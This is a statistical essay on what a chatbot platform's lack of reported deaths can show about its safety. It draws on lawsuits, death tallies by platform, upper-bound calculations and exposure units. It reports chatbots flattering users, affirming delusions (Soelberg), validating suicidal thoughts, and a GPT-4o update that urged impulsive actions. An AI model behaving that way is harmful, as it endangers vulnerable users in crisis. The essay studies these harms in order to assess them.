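# What zero reported incidents can and cannot show about a chatbot platform's safety

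## The claim and the public record of chatbot harms

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for homework, programming and office work, and also to talk about loneliness, illness and suicidal thoughts. Since 2023, lawsuits, police statements and news reports have linked dozens of deaths to such conversations. Most of these deaths involve OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a few involve other companies' chatbots.

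Given this uneven record, people may naturally conclude that a platform with no reported deaths is safer than one with many, and that its developer deserves the credit.

### The argument from a clean record

Below, a "reported incident" means a harm to a person that a lawsuit, news report, official document or incident database has publicly linked to a chatbot. A "clean record" means no reported incidents of a stated kind over a stated period. The kind and period matter because a platform can have a clean record for deaths but a poor one for lesser harms, or a record that was clean until last week.

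The strongest version of the argument compares two general-purpose chatbots that are open to the public and used by people in crisis. Over the same period, the first has many reported deaths and the second has none. Deaths happen in real use, sometimes after months of conversation, so they can expose failures that a developer's own tests miss. Design choices could also plausibly lead to deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint against OpenAI (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that represents several people suing the company, likewise blames design defects that it says make users dependent on the product. If the second developer made different choices and nobody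 has died, those choices look like the reason.

*Which AI Chatbot Is Safest?* (Achebe, 2026) makes a similar argument, although it claims a low incident rate rather than zero incidents, and most of the incidents it covers are harmful replies, not deaths. It ranks five chatbots by their publicly reported safety incidents from 2024 to early 2026 and concludes that Claude "has the lowest incident rate by a significant margin". It credits Anthropic, Claude's developer, and in particular Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against a written set of principles. The article adjusts for the number of users, which the crude version of the argument does not. But it gives no incident counts and provides a user figure only for ChatGPT, so readers cannot check the ranking. The article is a useful example of the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about Claude.

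### Deaths linked to chatbots, by platform

The table counts deaths that public sources had linked to a named chatbot by November 2026. It leaves out attackers who killed themselves. Different inclusion rules would produce somewhat different totals.

| Platform | Suicides | Killings, proven or alleged | Accidents and other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 12 | 18 | 3 | 33 |
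| Character.AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chai | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chatbot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 19 | 4 | 39 |

Eight of the 18 killings in the ChatGPT row happened in one mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The number of separate cases is therefore a better guide to how often something went wrong. There were 21 cases for ChatGPT and six for all the other platforms together.

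"Linked" means different things in different cases. The 16 suicides make up 15 cases, and in 11 of those the link is an allegation in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs typically say that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or drew the user away from family. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Three more cases rest on press accounts, including the earliest of the 15, from March 2023, in which a Belgian widow gave journalists her husband's conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. The remaining case accounts for two of the 16 deaths, those of two young women in India. It rests on a police statement that both had used ChatGPT to look for information about suicide, which is a much weaker connection than months of confiding in a chatbot.

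In the killings, the link to a chatbot usually comes from police, prosecutors or court testimony, and is often only that the suspect asked it questions related to the crime. In some cases the chatbot was more involved. For example, ChatGPT affirmed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions about his mother in long conversations before he killed her and then himself in August 2025. The complaint in the Tumbler Ridge case is mainly about what OpenAI knew and did. The company had banned the attacker's account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence, but its leadership decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

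The deaths in the last column had different causes. A 76-year-old man died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot persona that he took for a real woman. In the three ChatGPT cases, one person died of an overdose, a woman had a fatal seizure after cutting back her medication with the chatbot's advice, and police killed a man who was in a mental health crisis. Some accounts class his death as a suicide.

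None of these links is a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that the lawsuits assume a better understanding of suicide than anyone has, since clinicians often cannot predict it even in patients they are treating. This seems right as a warning about individual cases, but it is a weaker objection to comparing platforms, because epidemiologists routinely compare death rates without knowing why any particular person died. Such a comparison does require that deaths be counted by the same rule at both platforms, and the public record does not guarantee that.

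The number of people using chatbots also makes reported deaths hard to interpret. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, estimates that about 160 million people use ChatGPT for psychological support, and cites an estimate that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argues that some deaths are to be expected among so many people, since people in outpatient therapy die by suicide too. A list of deaths cannot show whether chatbots make such deaths more or less likely. Insel believes that design matters and that chatbots built for mental health can be safer than general ones, but he bases this on tests with dangerous prompts and a review of real conversations rather than a death count.

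### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

The litigation began in October 2024 with a suit against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the family's claims go ahead and, as Bloomberg Government reports, rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. Character.AI and its founders settled the case in January 2026, along with cases from Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms and before any jury had weighed the evidence on causation.

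Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case is still open. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT pointed Raine to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, four were about people who had died and three were about survivors, and six of the seven people were adults.

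State governments also began suing in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 further complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states' main charge is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. A state might win on that charge without any court deciding what caused a particular death. Among the private suits, Tech Justice Law describes one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two by people recovering from psychosis that they say ChatGPT caused.

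Many of the private suits are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which lets one court manage similar cases together. It included 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The table also lists 33 ChatGPT deaths, but the match is a coincidence, because many of those deaths have produced no lawsuit and some plaintiffs are survivors.

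The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Gemini user who died in October 2025, is suing Google for wrongful death. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a non-fatal case against the company, in which a North Carolina couple say that Gemini on a school-issued laptop coached their 13-year-old daughter towards suicide.

So far the civil courts have mostly decided which claims may proceed and where. Coverage of these suits up to 1 December 2026 describes no verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death. Criminal courts have gone further in some of the killings, and a British court sentenced the teenager in the DeepSeek case to life in prison. But a murder conviction establishes the killer's guilt without determining whether the chatbot contributed.

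### Who has a clean record, and for how long

Claude is the clearest candidate among the well-known chatbots. Two news searches on 6 December 2026 found no death publicly linked to it. Morgan & Morgan's *Claude Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) states more narrowly that, as of August 2026, there did not appear to be a widely reported suit alleging that Claude caused a child's suicide. Morgan & Morgan is a law firm looking for such cases, so it has good reason to mention one. Still, two searches can miss a local story or a sealed filing. They also did not cover Grok, Copilot or other chatbots, so the absence of those chatbots from the table is weaker evidence than Claude's.

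No deaths linked to Claude have been reported, but at least one non-fatal incident has. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1026* concerns a user who, while venting about suicidal thoughts, reportedly received replies from Claude, GPT and DeepSeek that treated suicide as a reasonable option. This is one person's account, but it is a reported incident under the definition above. The unqualified claim that Claude has "no reported incidents" is therefore wrong.

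A clean record can also end in a day. Gavalas died in October 2025, but his father did not sue until March 2026. Achebe, writing in the week of the lawsuit, describes Gemini's earlier incidents as mainly biased content and occasional bad health advice. In the five months between the death and the lawsuit, someone checking press reports could have concluded that Gemini had a clean record for deaths.

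### From a count to a rate

The number of deaths linked to a platform depends partly on how much people use it. In December 2025 PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, put ChatGPT's share of all generative AI traffic at about 71%. ChatGPT accounts for 12 of the 16 suicides in the table, or 75%. The similar shares suggest that ChatGPT's higher suicide count could come largely from its heavier use. They don't prove that the platforms are equally dangerous, because traffic is only a rough measure of use and 16 deaths is a small sample.

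Comparing platforms fairly requires a rate, which is the number of events divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have happened, often measured in user-years. One user-year is one person using a platform for one year, or two people using it for six months each.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that Platform A has 900 million user-years of use and 20 reported deaths, while Platform B has 20 million user-years and none. Neither is a real company. A's rate is

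20 ÷ 900,000,000 = 1 reported death per 45 million user-years.

In this invented example, B has no reported deaths, but it has had only 20 million user-years of use. If B were exactly as dangerous as A, and its deaths became public equally often, the expected number of reported deaths would be 20 ÷ 45, or about 0.44.

B's count of zero does not show that B is safer by design, for four reasons. The first is that deaths at this rate are rare and irregular, so a platform with an expected 0.44 deaths will often have none by chance, whatever its design.

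User-years are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because they count a person who asks for one recipe a month the same as a person who talks to the chatbot every night. If B's users spend less time on it, or rarely turn to it in a crisis, then 20 million user-years overstate how many chances B has had to fail.

A death enters the record only if someone finds the conversation and publicly links it to the death. That may happen less often for a small platform than for a famous one. The number of deaths that occurred on B could therefore be higher than the zero reported.

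Finally, the platforms may differ in their user mix, which includes users' ages, mental health, purposes and hours of use. If most of B's users are programmers at work, B could have a lower rate than A even with the same model and safeguards. Achebe attributes the lower incident rate of Microsoft's Copilot partly to people using it for work tasks, but doesn't ask whether the same might be true of Claude.

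## What a count of zero says about one platform's rate

A platform can have no reported deaths by chance, but a count of zero still makes very high rates unlikely. A short calculation gives an upper bound, the rate above which a count of zero would be surprising.

### Deriving the upper bound

Operations are easier to count than user-years, so consider n operations, each with the same probability p of causing a particular injury. One operation avoids the injury with probability 1 − p. If the operations are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the probability that all n avoid it is

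(1 − p)^n.

This probability falls as p rises. With 100 operations, a risk of 1% leaves a 37% chance of seeing no injuries, while a risk of 3% leaves only about 5%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the chance of seeing nothing exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This upper bound after n trials with no events is called the "rule of three."

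The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound for small samples. At n = 30, it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. With millions of trials, the difference is negligible.

Chatbot use is continuous and does not divide naturally into trials. For this case statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently and at a steady rate. If the rate is λ and the exposure is E, the expected number of events is λE and the probability of none is e^(−λE). Setting that to 0.05 gives

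λ = 2.996/E.

The arithmetic is the same whether E is in users, hours or conversations, although the choice of unit changes what the rate means.

A different confidence level changes only the constant. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form of the bound as −ln(α) divided by the exposure, where α is the chance of a clean record that one is willing to accept. For 99% confidence, the constant is 4.61. Some statisticians prefer a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end and has a constant of 3.69. Bland uses this version in *Detecting a single event* and concludes that it takes 350 cases without an event to be fairly sure that a risk is below 1%, compared with about 300 under the one-sided rule.

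### Surgeons and self-driving cars

The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when keyhole surgery was spreading quickly and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

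Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury in which the patient lost a limb or died. Yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. They therefore thought it premature to call keyhole surgery the best method based on a single study.

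Safety researchers face the same problem with self-driving cars. American drivers have a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the distance required. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

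### Platform B's upper bound

In the invented example, Platform B has no reported deaths in 20 million user-years. Its upper bound is

2.996 ÷ 20,000,000 = 15 reported deaths per 100 million user-years.

Platform A's observed rate in the same example is 2.2 per 100 million, so B's upper bound is nearly seven times as high. B's record is therefore compatible with B being either much safer than A or several times more dangerous. B would need about 135 million user-years without a reported death to bring its upper bound down to A's observed rate.

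The table shows how B's bound depends on the confidence level.

| Confidence level | Constant | B's upper bound per 100 million user-years (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, one-sided | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 95%, one-sided | 3.00 | 15 |
| 95%, two-sided | 3.69 | 18 |
| 99%, one-sided | 4.61 | 23 |

Even the 50% bound is above A's observed rate, so the conclusion that B's record is too short does not depend on an unusually strict standard of proof. Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use the 50% standard for vehicle components.

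The bound gets weaker if the claim covers several kinds of harm. Suppose B has no reported suicides, killings, overdoses, accidents or psychotic episodes. Each of the five zeros has an upper bound of 15 per 100 million, but the chance that at least one of these bounds is too low can be well above 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by replacing −ln(α) with ln(M/α), where M is the number of kinds of event. With five kinds, the constant rises to 4.61 and B's bound for each kind rises to 23 per 100 million.

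M must include every kind of harm checked. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the kinds with no events makes the stated confidence too high. This mistake is easy to make with chatbots because people can look at the record first and then choose a kind of harm with no reported incidents.

### What the bound does not mean

An upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million user-years is not an estimate of B's actual rate. The calculation uses only B's exposure and its count of zero, so an excellent chatbot and a terrible one with the same record would get the same bound. These figures don't justify calling B either seven times as dangerous as A or perfectly safe.

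A single best estimate is harder to find. The usual method divides events by exposure, which gives B a rate of zero, and few people would believe that. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) instead, where n is the exposure. They argue that decision-makers need a sense of the likely risk as well as the worst case. Their formula gives B a rate of 2 per 100 million user-years, close to A's observed 2.2. This similarity is not evidence that the platforms are equally safe, because the formula gives 2 for any platform with B's exposure and no events.

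The bound means that if B's true rate were 15, a count of zero would occur one time in 20, and less often if the rate were higher. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 15. A probability about the rate itself requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different rates were before anyone saw the record.

The 95% is how often the method gives a correct upper bound over many uses. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* illustrates this with a simulated production line. The program tested items until it found a defect, calculated 3/n, where n was the number of good items before the defect, and repeated this 10,000 times at each of three known defect rates. About 95% of the bounds were above the true rate. Any single bound was either right or wrong, and someone who didn't know the true rate couldn't have told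 which.

People with statistical training often get this wrong too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statisticians, and found that people often read confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. Hanley, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, still warns about such errors and, in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* (2026), urges teachers to start by asking which true values could have produced the data.

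*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, points out that the 95% confidence level holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation do. Here, those assumptions include independent events and a steady rate, and there are reasons to doubt both for chatbots. The bound also covers only deaths that become public, so the rate of all deaths could be higher.

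### Heavy users and faulty releases

The risk probably differs between light and heavy users. Even so, 15 per 100 million is a valid upper bound on the average rate among the people who used B, as long as one user's death does not make another's more likely.

But the rate for the people most at risk may be much higher than the average. Suppose heavy users account for 1% of B's exposure, or 200,000 user-years, and all of its risk. The upper bound on their rate is then 2.996 ÷ 200,000, or about 1,500 per 100 million user-years, 100 times the bound on the average. If B later attracted more such users, its overall rate could rise without any change to the model.

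Faulty releases are a more serious problem for the calculation because they break the assumption of independence. A model update can reach a very large number of people at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more inclined to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns and began withdrawing the update three days later.

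The lawsuits against OpenAI also suggest that incidents cluster. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that many of them, including several wrongful death suits, centre on GPT-4o. This is only suggestive, since GPT-4o was also heavily used and the suits contain allegations, not findings. Still, if one model or update can cause several deaths, a platform can go a long time without any and then have many.

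A period with no reported deaths can be only weak evidence against a high long-run rate if deaths come in clusters. Suppose a platform averages 3 reported deaths per 20 million user-years over the long run. If the deaths are independent, about 5% of periods with that much use will have none. If all the deaths instead come from faulty releases that affect one period in ten and cause 30 deaths each time, the average is still 3 per period, but 90% of periods will have none.

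Medical statisticians often use the negative binomial distribution for events that bunch together more than the Poisson distribution allows. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), which applies it to asthma trials, gives the probability that a patient has no events. With μ for the expected number of events, the formula is

(1 + φμ)^(−1/φ),

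where φ measures the extra variation. One can apply the same formula to a platform's total count. When φ is close to zero, B's upper bound is the familiar 15 per 100 million user-years. It rises to 35 when φ is 0.5 and to 95 when φ is 1. B's own record is no help in choosing between these values, because a single count of zero does not reveal how tightly the events would have clustered.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they test software. If test runs may be correlated, a long series of successes can have explanations in which the software is still unreliable, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs other evidence to rule them out. In the worst cases it considers, confidence that the software is as reliable as required stays at zero no matter how many more tests succeed. For a chatbot, the other evidence might include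 tests of each version before its public release.

Several people can also die in a single incident, as in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The blog Driverless Future criticises safety calculations for self-driving cars, including RAND's, for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. By the same reasoning, B's bound of 15 applies to fatal incidents, and the bound on deaths would be higher if some incidents killed more than one person.

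### When the model changes

A platform's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. By May 2025, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, according to Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that period contributed to the exposure of several models.

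If only a quarter of B's exposure was on its current version, that version has a clean record over just 5 million user-years. Its upper bound is

2.996 ÷ 5,000,000 = 60 reported deaths per 100 million user-years.

This is about 27 times A's observed rate. The earlier figure of 15 is still a valid bound on B's average rate across all versions, but someone deciding whether to use B today needs to know about the current version.

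Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since many updates barely change how a model responds to a person in distress. With frequent updates, no version would build up a useful record. But carrying the whole record forward assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and that needs its own evidence.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much evidence an old system's record provides about its replacement in safety-critical software. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system almost never fails and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the remaining 10% of doubt allows for a new system that fails every time, so the worst-case expected chance of failure is about 10% per use. Nobody would expect a chatbot update to be that bad,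 but only evidence about the new system can rule that out. Littlewood and colleagues also found that even an assessor who is certain that the new software is better will be too optimistic if they start from their beliefs about the old software's reliability when assessing the new.

Version changes can also make a bad record a poor guide to the current model. Some or all of Platform A's 20 deaths may have involved a model that A has since retired, in which case the rate of 2.2 deaths per 100 million user-years could be too high for the current model. It could also be too low if A's latest release is faulty.

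## What to divide by: users, hours or conversations at risk

All the bounds on Platform B so far divide by user-years. Other units give very different numbers from the same clean record. Car safety researchers can divide by miles, since every mile driven is a chance to crash, but chatbots have no equally obvious unit. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, when they applied methods from disease surveillance to AI incidents. They divided by miles for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes they had to use the number of people who had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, a much weaker guide to how often anyone makes a deepfake.

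### One zero in six units

More detail about the invented Platform B shows how much the unit matters. Suppose B's 20 million user-years came from 10 million weekly users over two years, and 40 million people opened an account at some point. The average weekly user spends an hour on B and sends 25 messages each week. ChatGPT users sent messages at about the same rate in mid-2025, when United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* put the total at 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users.

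The last unit is the at-risk conversation, in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm or another stated danger. Suppose 0.15% of B's users have such a conversation in a given week, and we count one per user per week.

| Unit | B's exposure (invented) | Upper bound on reported deaths per 100 million units | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered account | 40 million | 7.5 | What is the risk to someone who signs up, including people who soon leave? |
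| Weekly user | 10 million | 30 | How many deaths could two years bring among a user base of this size? |
| User-year | 20 million | 15 | What is the risk to a person who uses B for a year? |
| Hour | 1.04 billion | 0.29 | What is the risk in an hour of use? |
| Message | 26 billion | 0.012 | What is the risk per message sent? |
| At-risk conversation | 1.56 million | 192 | What is the risk when someone in danger turns to B? |

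All the bounds are correct, but the largest is almost 17,000 times the smallest. Someone who wants B to look safe can quote the bound per message, and a critic can quote the bound per at-risk conversation.

Registered accounts are the easiest unit to inflate, because the total includes people who tried the chatbot only once and counts people with several accounts more than once. A count of weekly users ignores time, so a platform that has had 10 million weekly users for two months gets the same denominator as one that has had 10 million for two years.

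Dividing incidents by hours or messages accounts for heavy use, but it also makes a platform that keeps people talking look safer. This is misleading if long conversations are part of the danger, as OpenAI's admission about its safeguards suggests.

Dividing by at-risk conversations comes closest to measuring how well a chatbot's design works, since safeguards against suicide matter little in a conversation about a recipe. But if a chatbot makes lonely people suicidal, the extra at-risk conversations enlarge the denominator and lower the rate. The denominator can also leave out conversations that preceded a death. The man who died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot persona, for example, may never have shown any sign of suicidal thinking.

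The choice of unit affects a comparison of two platforms only if the average user has more hours or at-risk conversations on one than on the other. B's upper bound per user-year is 6.7 times A's observed rate, so B's bound would fall below A's rate in another unit only if a user-year on B contained more than 6.7 times as much of that unit as a user-year on A. If A's users spent an hour a week on the chatbot and B's spent seven, B's bound per hour would be slightly below A's rate, and its clean record would begin to suggest that it is safer per hour of use.

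### What companies publish

Companies mostly publish user numbers, and they count users in different ways. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collected the figures available in October 2026, along with estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm that applies the same method to every app.

| Platform | Company's own figure | Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
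|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 900 million monthly (May 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | not given |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | not given |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |

OpenAI's weekly count is stricter than Google's monthly one because it leaves out people who use a chatbot only once a month. Google's figure for Gemini users is 36% higher than Sensor Tower's for the same month, so the rate of deaths per Gemini user would be 36% higher if calculated with Sensor Tower's figure.

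A current user count also overstates past exposure when a platform is growing fast. The News in Data cites estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. Multiplying the latest figure by one year gives 157 million user-years, but if the app grew by a steady percentage each month, the true total was about 52 million. Claude had far fewer users than it does now for much of the period in which no deaths linked to it were reported.

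OpenAI publishes more about use than the other companies, but largely in relative terms. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by topic and by users' age, and ranks countries by messages per person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as someone who has sent a message in the past seven days, and shows growth relative to July 2023. It also reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. A year of use by an established user is therefore more exposure than a year by a newcomer, so counting users overstates use on a platform where most users are new.

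None of these sources gives hours of use or a count of at-risk conversations. The main public evidence on at-risk conversations is a single estimate from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 0.15% estimate

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people, the figure Insel cites.

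OpenAI also reported that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 1.25 million messages a day. The percentages for users and messages differ in definition as well as unit, because only the one for messages includes implicit signs.

The heise online article *ChatGPT* confused users with conversations. It reported the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations, but multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. If users averaged ten conversations a week, 0.15% of conversations would be 12 million.

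OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. Its software has to find rare conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones, and it can't catch a useful share of them without raising some false alarms. Suppose, for example, that 0.05% of users are at risk, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, roughly three times the true share. OpenAI does not say whether its estimate corrects for such errors.

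The company's follow-up four months later, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), updated the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new at-risk share. When OpenAI launched a feature in 2026 that can alert a friend of a user at risk, Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* still used the older figure of more than a million people out of 800 million. Applying 0.15% to the latest figure of 1.2 billion weekly users gives 1.8 million people, but this estimate assumes that the share stayed the same while the user base grew by half.

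### From a weekly share to a yearly one

The 0.15% figure covers one week. The share of users who show such signs at some point in a year depends on how often the same people show them in other weeks.

Consider a fixed group of people who all use ChatGPT every week. If the same people show signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If different people do so every week, it is

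52 × 0.15% = 7.8%.

For 800 million users, the number of people at risk over a year must lie between 1.2 million and 62 million. If each person at risk shows signs in ten weeks of the year on average, the yearly share is 7.8% ÷ 10, or 0.78%.

Dividing a year's deaths by the number of people at risk in one week overstates each person's yearly risk by up to 52 times. One way to avoid this is to count user-weeks, so that a person who shows signs in ten different weeks counts ten times. The yearly total is then 52 × 0.15% of the average number of weekly users, whether or not the same people show signs each week.

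### Mengesha and colleagues' framework

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the most developed attempt to relate chatbot harm to exposure. They wanted to know whether a kind of harm is becoming more or less common per use, given that few laws require anyone to report AI incidents and most public data comes from news stories.

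Their method starts with a precisely worded question in four parts, which they call SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to be counted.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

The claim that a chatbot "has no reported incidents" does not specify which users, what harm or what period it covers. A usable claim would give the number of suicides in each calendar year among Platform B's users who show signs of suicidal intent.

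The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure, and grades the evidence for each. The top tier is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. The second is a combination of several partial sources, and the third is a plausible range from experts. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The final result gets the weaker of the two grades.

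Finally, the analyst compares two periods. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure is falling, and "escalating" if both are rising. Two other categories cover falling exposure, and anything too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

#### What the incident databases contain

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They asked how many conversations there were in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

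They began with two public databases. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in total. It contained two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were broader stories that covered many people.

A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented. Its total went from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the broader stories account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The model seems to have counted people who were exposed as people who were harmed.

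The other database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to harm). It had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. Counting every match as an incident would have overstated the 2025 total by a factor of about 25.

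#### Four million conversations, then twelve million

These counts are far too small to measure how often chatbots respond badly, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate from other sources. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all chatbots. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, and applying that share gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

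They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had an at-risk conversation each week. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The 2025 total is an average of roughly 155 million weekly users × 0.15% × 52 weeks. Strictly speaking, these totals count user-weeks, so someone who had five such conversations in one week counts once.

To estimate the harm, they used OpenAI's test results for different models and assumed that chatbots gave an undesired response in 60% of at-risk conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give an estimated 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

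| US estimate, all chatbots | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Failure share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The failure share is the second row divided by the first. The paper gives the change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction is inverted, since 3 ÷ 1.7 is about 1.8. The correct calculation is 1.7 ÷ 3, which gives 0.56 with unrounded figures. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the trend is mitigating, with more undesired responses in total but fewer per at-risk conversation.

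The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the trend. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without encouraging suicide.

The direction of the change is better supported. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standard on self-harm became 65% less common in real use after its 2025 improvements. The company is assessing its own product, but the estimate does at least cover ordinary conversations.

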